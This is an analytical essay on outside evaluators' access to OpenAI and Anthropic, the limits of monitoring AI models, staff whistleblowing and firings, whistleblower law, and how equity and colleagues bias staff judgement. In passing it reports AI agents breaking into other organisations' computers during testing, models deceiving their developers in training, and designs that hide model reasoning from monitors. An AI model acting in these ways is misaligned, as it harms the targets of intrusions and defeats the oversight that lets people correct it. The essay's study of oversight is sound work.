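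Apollo can suggest which OpenAI staff to talk to, but OpenAI selects them. Apollo can publish information based on what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can see the logs for that period, it can check the claim and publish it, subject to redactions. If the logs are outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

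These terms still improve on the summer pilot because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its findings, a right Apollo calls essential. Readers who know that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion can trust that conclusion less, while an undisclosed redaction would mislead them.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators, but he says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement presents them as support for the White House Accord, the companies' September promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. It doesn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is backing away from it. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

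The terms support his main point. An employee studying whether models subvert their developers wouldn't normally need an agreed list of questions, or have to send follow-up queries about confidential matters through the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluation teams. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted outsiders to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

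Apollo also accepted less access than it had called for. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November it agreed to "scoped rules of access" and called the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. This was probably a sensible compromise, because an evaluator that holds out for ideal terms may learn nothing. But it would be a poor one if other companies adopted the same terms as the standard.

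OpenAI says this is a first phase and that longer embedded projects will follow, so the pledge could still be fulfilled. Apollo didn't announce when its four months of work would start, so the earliest it could finish is mid-March 2027.

### Six people and a large company

The Anthropic agreement faces different objections. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier company. With employee-level access, the six have as much to read as an employee does, from incident reports to training records, and they also have to design their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach and to leave the rest unexamined.

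A rough calculation supports him when the problem is rare. Suppose a model tries to deceive its developers in one of every 10,000 training episodes, and six evaluators each read 50 episodes a day for 20 working days. They would read 6,000 episodes and have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one attempt. They would do better if they read the episodes that the company's monitors had flagged, but then they would miss whatever the monitors missed. METR's plan to test OpenAI's monitors as well as its largest training run therefore makes sense.

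The objection is weaker for narrow questions. Two researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and METR noticed that a survey was poor evidence without having access to the whole of Anthropic. Six people can check a few of a company's most important claims each year, but they can't vouch for everything else. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope and limits of its work.

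SE Gyges thinks the arrangement isn't a meaningful check. Besides the small staff, he objects that METR is socially close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss examiners because it dislikes their report, and the regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such protection from Anthropic or power over it.

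Publication rights give METR some protection. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report, METR could presumably say so publicly, and the company would look as if it had something to hide. That threat works while governments and customers are paying attention. It would be less effective in a close race, when a company might accept a week of bad press to avoid a delay of months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions, and none of these agreements obliges a company to act on the evaluators' findings.

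Sources disagree about how voluntary the access was. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, political pressure forced it to, after a summer of incidents and the White House Accord. Either way, OpenAI set most of the terms, and a government could have set different ones. As Tom's Guide observes, the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what reaches the public.

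Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but it commits them to less than Amodei proposed. METR works with Google and Meta, and xAI has given METR access and free use of models for some of METR's research. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described Google's testing of its Gemini models in November as a mix of automated tests and attacks by specialist teams, and noted that much of the industry's testing still happens inside the companies.

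### How much of the insider's advantage remains

The six METR employees at Anthropic can now see almost as much about risk as the company's staff can. They probably see more of how the company assesses danger than many of its engineers do, and they can publish conclusions that its staff might have to keep private. Apollo's team at OpenAI has probably learned a good deal too, but within limits that an employee on the equivalent team wouldn't usually face.

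Very few people are in this position. METR's team is about 5% of the size of Anthropic's safety staff, which Glass.ai counted at 119. Nearly all of the thousand or so people who work on safety outside the companies still have no more access than before. They can benefit from what the embedded evaluators publish, especially if the reports explain how a dangerous behaviour arose in training, but reading a summary of the evidence is much less useful than running their own experiments.

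Visiting evaluators also get access only to evaluate. A researcher who wants to try a new method of supervising a model, or to build a safeguard into the next release, needs permission to make changes. Visiting evaluators also lack the advantages Neel Nanda has at Google DeepMind, such as writing the code himself and knowing the engineers who run Gemini.

Being able to compare companies could eventually become the evaluators' greatest advantage. Apollo argues that outside specialists in scheming can spread their research over several developers, which would otherwise each have to build the expertise themselves. Because METR has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, it might find that one company's monitors catch a problem that the other's miss. Whether it can share the remedy depends on the confidentiality terms, and The Straits Times reports that companies already worry about evaluators carrying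 their secrets to rivals.

A researcher who wants to join Anthropic mainly to learn how it manages its risks could now reasonably consider METR instead, if METR has an opening. The autumn agreements have changed very little for researchers who need the newest models for their own experiments.

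## Who can speak about risks, and at what cost

People inside a company are usually the first to know about a danger, so how much outsiders learn about it depends heavily on what employees can say and what they lose by saying it. METR's six researchers at Anthropic, for example, can read incident reports and use internal tools, but they will often need an employee to tell them where the problems are. That employee has signed contracts with the company, may have unvested shares, and may have to explain the conversation to her manager.

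### What keeps employees quiet

Employees face several restraints on speaking about risks. If a company removes one, the others remain, so staff may still keep quiet even after their employer tells them they are free to criticise it.

| Restraint | What it discourages | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect trade secrets | Revealing model designs, training methods and other confidential facts | Continues |
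| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | Continues for as long as the agreement says, which can be for life |
| Approval of publications | Publishing research or essays that the company dislikes | Ends, except for confidential material |
| Unvested shares | Resigning early, or doing anything that risks dismissal | Ends, because the person has already lost them |
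| Fear of dismissal | Disagreeing openly, or talking to outsiders | Ends, though other employers may be wary |

The duty to protect trade secrets is the easiest to defend, since a rival could copy a secret design and a criminal could misuse some safety findings. An employee bound by it can still give the opinion that AI might kill everyone. But she can't say that a particular design change will make the next model harder to monitor, which is information a regulator could do much more with.

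Unvested shares discourage employees from leaving, but not from speaking out afterwards, because those who leave lose the shares whether or not they speak. Employees who stay have more to lose from being fired. Suppose an employee expects $1 million in shares over the next two years and thinks a critical post carries a 5% risk of getting her fired immediately. The expected cost of the post is then $50,000, not counting lost salary. In practice, most people would find the risk much harder to estimate.

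### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to cancel departing employees' vested equity, the shares they had already earned. It asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Its documents allowed it to cancel the equity of anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement.

Suppose a researcher leaving OpenAI had $2 million in vested equity and another $1 million still to vest. She lost the unvested $1 million by leaving. If she also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, she risked losing the vested $2 million, so most of the potential cost came from keeping her freedom to speak.

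Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit papers, which included a promise not to criticise the company and put his vested equity at risk if he didn't sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, says he gave it up, as he then expected he would. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, removed the clause from its exit papers, and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause.

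The change came from bad publicity, after one employee had been willing to lose a fortune. The law offered him little protection, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and the duty of confidentiality remained. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. According to the National Whistleblower Center, anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that year that the company's non-disclosure agreements silenced whistleblowers.

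Former staff used their new freedom. That summer OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI, and Kokotajlo co-signed a letter to the governor accusing the company of betraying its original plans. The signatories wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Under the old agreement, they could have lost their equity for writing that. The governor still vetoed the bill.

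### Permission to publish

A frontier AI company can usually decide what its employees publish about their work. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had left in protest, so he might have been inclined to see the worst, but Brundage, who had helped write the publication rules and left on much better terms, also found the constraints too much.

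Carlsmith's terms with Anthropic for public writing seem to be freer, though it is hard to tell how much they allow in practice. His frankest statement about Anthropic, that it has a serious chance of playing an important part in a disaster, comes from the essay he published before his first day. A better test will be whether he can write as bluntly about a decision the company has just made.

Most recruits also have less bargaining power than Carlsmith did. He already had a good job and a readership, and Anthropic wanted him for his thinking and writing. A 25-year-old engineer who asked for special publishing terms would have less to offer in return, though she would risk little by asking before she signed.

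### Speaking without resigning

The easiest way to raise a concern is to tell someone inside the company, and if it works, outsiders may never hear about it. It failed at OpenAI in 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about the case. Citing *The New York Times*, the letter says two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to keep the releases on schedule.

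The two employees were probably right about the monitoring. In October OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI didn't mention the employees' warnings when it answered a letter from one of them in August. The public learned of the warnings only through the press.

Some employees publicly voice alarm about AI risks and stay at their companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him in a post that put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling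 with our lives'*).

His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems, posted a longer statement in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are more worried, and that current techniques can push a model towards behaving better but can't be relied on to align it. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

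These statements are valuable because Hubinger and Marks know the current research, and neither had to give up his job to make them. Readers also can't attribute them to a grudge against a former employer. But neither man revealed a secret or attacked a particular decision, and their account of why companies keep building AI is close to Anthropic's own. An employee who publicly cited confidential test results to argue that Anthropic should cancel its next model would be taking a much bigger risk.

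The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a 10 September post by OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni, who gave the same estimate as Hubinger. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired both of them on 1 October.

### Resigning in public

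A public resignation shows that the speaker is sincere, because she has given something up. Three cases from 2026 suggest that the reaction depends a good deal on what the person says and when.

In February Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, some of them very publicly. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years as a researcher and explained why in *The New York Times*. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT and, according to KFGO, thought it could lead to users being manipulated.

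Hitzig objected to one decision, which readers could judge for themselves and OpenAI could still have reversed. Sharma's objection was much broader, and it is harder to say what Anthropic should have done in response. Hitzig's essay is the better model for someone who wants to change a policy, though the policy she opposed has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people than most such warnings do. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was an unusual witness because he was leaving work that makes AI more powerful, rather than safety research. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that staff at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation.

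Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed for six, as Axios' *Scoop* reports. He told Axios that this left him with nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is a good answer to people who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, but an incomplete one, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. However, he has called OpenAI irresponsible, which someone trying to raise its share price would be unlikely to do.

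Coxon told Axios that he was worried about what the pressure to outlast competitors would lead Anthropic to do later, but that he hadn't seen it compromise safety for that reason. He did not allege specific wrongdoing, so his warning contains little that an investigator could follow up. The public learned mainly that someone who had done the work thought it was too dangerous to continue.

### What followed Coxon's post

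Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios later reported 115 million views for the announcement, which is a safer description because one person can view a post several times. The audience was very large either way, even though the content wasn't new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher already gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

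Decisions that changed because of the post are harder to find. Within a week, Amodei and Altman had both endorsed pacing the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, places their endorsement after Coxon's resignation but doesn't say he caused it. They were already under pressure. In July, more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to pace AI, and since then several models had broken into other organisations' computers. Coxon may have brought the announcements forward by making silence more awkward.

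On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch, through a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, saying Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) does not link the bill to Coxon, who may have had nothing to do with it.

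Outsiders deserve some of the credit for the attention Coxon received. He called the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face break-in, published less than two weeks before he resigned, "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment." Although he worked in the industry and had previously been at OpenAI, he learned what OpenAI's agents had done from three visiting investigators. His position as an insider gave him the standing to tell the public how worried it should be about what they found.

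A resignation can also weaken a company's safety work. Coxon's departure took nobody off Anthropic's safety teams, but if one of Shlegeris's ten worried employees at a careless company resigned in the same way, the company would lose a tenth of the people trying to prevent a disaster. It might also lose the next warning that employee would have given.

### Leaving quietly

Many more people leave without explaining why. After about half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024, The Decoder quoted Kokotajlo describing them as people "individually giving up" without coordinating. He thought they left because, like him, they believed OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

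The evidence supports him in some cases. Jan Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and Kokotajlo himself had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. But OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company to build superintelligence. People who move to a competitor may distrust one employer's leaders without thinking that everyone should stop, and some may just prefer the new job.

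The silence of people who left OpenAI before the end of May 2024 is especially hard to interpret. William Saunders, of the Superalignment team, left in February of that year, Ryan Lowe in March and Cullen O'Keefe in April. Someone who left in those months and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have signed an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company or mention the agreement. The silence of departing staff was therefore unreliable evidence that OpenAI was treating safety well, because the company had paid for some of it.

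A researcher who leaves quietly keeps her friendships and her chances of working with the company again, and she can still advise a government in private. An evaluator might also find her easier to hire, since the companies it works with would have less reason to object.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over the dismissals began with the design question of whether people would still be able to read the reasoning of future models. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on preserving this ability. Their co-authors came from several companies and included Jasmine Wang. In the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, some employees at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

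Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, so he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

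Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to work on it. Korbak told colleagues he feared METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

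On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of their chats with him were set to delete messages after a chosen time. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

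OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's statement that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

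The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says he heard he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni heard he was fired for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

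Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work, and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

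OpenAI's account has some basis. Somebody had told reporters about a closely guarded design, and these researchers had been arguing about designs of that kind with someone outside the company. They had also used disappearing messages on an app that OpenAI hadn't approved. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never gives such information to reporters. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is fair, but neither side can use the deleted messages to prove its case.

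The dismissals are also weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for opinions alone. Balesni and Korbak had published their opinions three weeks earlier, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter that asked for a way to pace AI. They more likely got into trouble through contact with outsiders on a subject where safety and commercial secrecy overlap. They may have shared something they shouldn't have, or OpenAI may have mistaken permitted conversations for a leak, perhaps because it disliked what they were campaigning for. Balesni said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

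Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is true. OpenAI hasn't said what Korbak did wrong, so an employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator doesn't know what to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has a reason to emphasise this, but their fear is plausible. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help OpenAI if it really has no objection to such conversations.

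OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. When it fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Each of these dismissals could have been justified, but outsiders can't check, and after several, employees may reasonably suspect a pattern.

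On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three's main fear was that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to break with METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI and METR signed their more limited agreement in November. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

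Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October. In a letter organised by Greg Casar of Texas, they asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why that was grounds for dismissal. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer, and by 17 November OpenAI had resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

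### What the law protects

American law gives little protection to employees who warn about AI risks. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single whistleblower law. A federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. State laws mostly protect only people who report that someone has broken the law, though New York is an exception. Training a dangerous model usually breaks no law, so an employee who warned the government about one might have no protection.

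California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain people in the company. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

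That threshold could exclude useful warnings. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and an employee who had foreseen only the break-in might have struggled to show that the danger was catastrophic. She could have argued that models which break out of a test might do something far worse later, but her job would have depended on a court agreeing. The law also doesn't cover most of the people who build the models. Coxon, who worked on training, probably wouldn't have been covered.

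The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who need only reasonably believe that what they report is true. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, where the public can't see them. Unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud, the bill offers no financial reward.

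The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill through the fast procedure that had failed for Kennedy's kill switch, but it was still pending on 5 November.

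Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed it without equivalent whistleblower protection, employees could have less protection than they do now.

European rules are broader in some ways. The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The directive protects people who report inside a company or to the authorities and, in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press. But it covers only reports of breaches. Most frontier researchers work in California or London, outside the EU, so the directive is of little use to them.

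None of these laws clearly covers the conversations Korbak and Balesni say they were having with researchers at nonprofits. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company. A law could also protect reports to accredited evaluators, which will matter more as companies let them in. Even then, a dismissed employee would have to show that her report was the reason, which will be hard if the company can point to a deleted message or an email she shouldn't have opened.

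### What outsiders can say

Someone with no connection to a frontier company can call for it to close without risking shares or a job there, but has difficulty getting people to listen. Campaigners had been warning of extinction for years before Coxon did. He reached an audience of millions with much the same message because he had just left a frontier company.

Outsiders who want first-hand knowledge must accept some restraints. Evaluators who enter a company sign confidentiality terms, and their reports go through redaction. They also have an interest in being invited back, as METR and Redwood's investigators admitted. KJZZ reports that METR declined to comment when OpenAI fired Korbak, the company's own contact for that investigation. Publicly defending him would have been risky for a nonprofit hoping for deeper access to OpenAI, though METR may have had good reasons for its silence, such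 as not knowing what had happened.

An outsider can also put the employees who talk to them at risk. Greenblatt kept his career after OpenAI suspected him of the leak, while the employees who had talked to him lost their jobs. An evaluator who wants candid answers from staff therefore has to protect them as carefully as a journalist protects a source, which is difficult when the company selects the staff, supplies the computers and may inspect their phones.

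The design of new models is probably the hardest subject for anyone to discuss openly. It is a trade secret for employees, and Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes it. Hindustan Times reports that after the Astra story appeared, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but said publicly that he too was worried about a race to build AI that nobody can monitor. He could raise the subject because he is OpenAI's chief scientist. A less senior employee who thinks her company is about to start that race can say she is worried about AI in general, but she can't disclose the design that worries her.

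## How money and colleagues affect judgement on both sides

Some critics think a job at a frontier company changes what an employee believes, which would affect what she tells people even if she is free to speak. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told people who had joined a company to influence it that they were deluded and should quit.

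In 2016 Elmore still favoured getting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because AI companies were small and a few recruits might set their standards. She thinks that chance ended around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. In her view one more person can't change a company of a thousand that answers to investors, and "the influence goes entirely the other way". She also thinks the damage reaches people who never take such a job. Some keep quiet about the danger because they might want one later, and others because they defer to friends who have one.

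She and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to her, both offered only impressions, and she admitted that she had left out much of her evidence. Cotton-Barratt said that corruption didn't seem inevitable to him. He also thought that career worries silence people who want jobs in AI policy more than people who deal with frontier companies.

A commenter called Jason had no opinion on whether everyone should quit, but he thought two of the post's claims were worth pondering: that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their beliefs, and that they overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. He pointed out that across a whole group, the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive, though he suspected that almost everyone thinks they exert more than they receive.

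An invented example shows how a newcomer's views can shift far more than those of her colleagues. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and joins 99 colleagues who put it at 10%, so the average is now 10.3%. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, she drops to about 25% and each colleague rises to 10.15%. In total she has moved them as much as they have moved her, but the change in each colleague is too small to notice. The example treats all colleagues as equal, though, and some have far more power than others. A newcomer who persuades one executive to delay a release may have achieved a lot, even if her own estimate has fallen by then.

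### Who joins

A company's staff can end up with similar opinions without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified for its safety team, and half of them think the company does more good than harm. If 20 of those 50 join and five of the 50 doubters do, 80% of the recruits approve of the company on their first day. That share rises further if the doubters leave sooner, as Irving suspects they do.

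80,000 Hours expects managers and colleagues at AI companies to be keen to describe the good their work does, and mostly honest about it. But it warns applicants that companies tend to employ people who believe in their decisions, so it recommends looking at what a company has spent or given up for safety as well as what its staff think.

The recruits believed the same things before they joined, so selection of this kind isn't corruption. But it makes agreement among staff poor evidence that the company is right. It is also a problem for Elmore's argument, because an outsider who meets 25 employees and finds that 20 approve of their employer can't tell whether the job persuaded them.

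### What staff own

Pay could affect belief much more directly, and Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 showed how much money is involved. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The seven co-founders' shares may inflate that average. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion, so their whole holding is worth about $140 billion. If the reported total includes that holding, everyone else averages about $17 million, and recent recruits presumably have much less.

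An engineer who owns shares in her AI company loses money if it stops, slows down a lot or falls behind a rival, so the shares mainly put pressure on her opinion of what the company should do. They put less pressure on her estimate of the danger, because she can believe that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and still get rich.

Planning to give the money away doesn't remove this pressure. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. At the listing price, each would keep around $4 billion after giving away 80%. A shareholder who plans to donate also has an unselfish reason to want the price to rise, because she will have more to give. One commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* guessed that quitting could plausibly cut an employee's donations by $100,000 a year, and thought those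 donations would do more good than quitting. Elmore doubted that many employees donated, and thought they could earn similar salaries elsewhere.

80,000 Hours has better evidence that pay affects when people leave than that it affects what they believe. Pay at these companies usually rewards staying, at least for the first few years, and some people have found that it kept them there longer than they thought right. Staying longer isn't the same as changing one's mind, but someone who is uncomfortable staying in a job she thinks is harmful can either leave or decide that the job is less harmful than she thought, and the second is easier.

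### Colleagues and better evidence

Colleagues could change someone's beliefs even if nobody owned shares. Even Nanda, who leads a team, says he finds it hard to disagree with the people around him. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at a frontier company for this reason. The organisation expects people's views to drift but thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because staff at the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. The danger is greatest for someone who joins correctly believing that the company is too careless.

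Colleagues may also have good arguments, and staff see things that outsiders don't. An employee may rightly become less worried after watching a monitor catch a misbehaving model, or more worried after watching a rushed safety test. Carlsmith left himself free to move towards his colleagues' views because he saw no strong reason to distrust his own future conclusions.

That is a fair position, but a person whose views had drifted for bad reasons would probably feel the same way. Carlsmith published his estimate of the danger before he started, which gives other people a way to check. If he gives a much lower figure in a few years, readers can ask what he learned and decide whether it justifies the change.

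Such a check fails when the reason is confidential. Embedded evaluators could help, because METR's six researchers at Anthropic see much of the same evidence as the company's risk staff, and METR takes no money from Anthropic. If the two groups usually agree, the staff's opinions probably rest on the evidence, but if METR is regularly more worried, pay or selection becomes the more likely explanation. METR's criticism of the February risk report was one such disagreement, but it came before METR had this access.

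### Precautions

80,000 Hours advises people who join a frontier AI company to keep friends outside it, and above all to avoid talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. It suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group if they can. It also recommends having savings and regularly checking whether they could still leave. It thinks the people best suited to these jobs are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, but this helps only those who can judge that about themselves.

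Carlsmith already owned shares in other companies that stand to gain from AI, and he tries to live so that he would be comfortable if those shares and his Anthropic equity lost value. Asked about ordinary investments in AI companies, Elmore called them hazardous because they tie the investor's success to the company's. By that standard, quite a few outsiders with pension funds also have a small conflict of interest.

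Jason suggested that employees spend much less than they earn and publicly name "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would leave. A public line is probably the best protection against gradual change, because people draw it before they have changed. But whoever drew it can redraw it later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Jason thought it possible that no precaution works.

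Carlsmith's precautions didn't satisfy Elmore, who publicly accused him of selling out when he moved to Anthropic. She promotes an interview about the dispute in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*.

### What staff say about the danger

Several staff at AI companies have given high estimates of the risk from AI, which we would not expect if pay and colleagues made people complacent. Hubinger and Balesni gave estimates more than double the 5% that was typical in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, but the comparison is poor because the two men chose to speak up and answered a different question four years later. Samuel Marks says that more senior staff at AI companies are more worried. That could be because they know more, or because worried people were the first to join.

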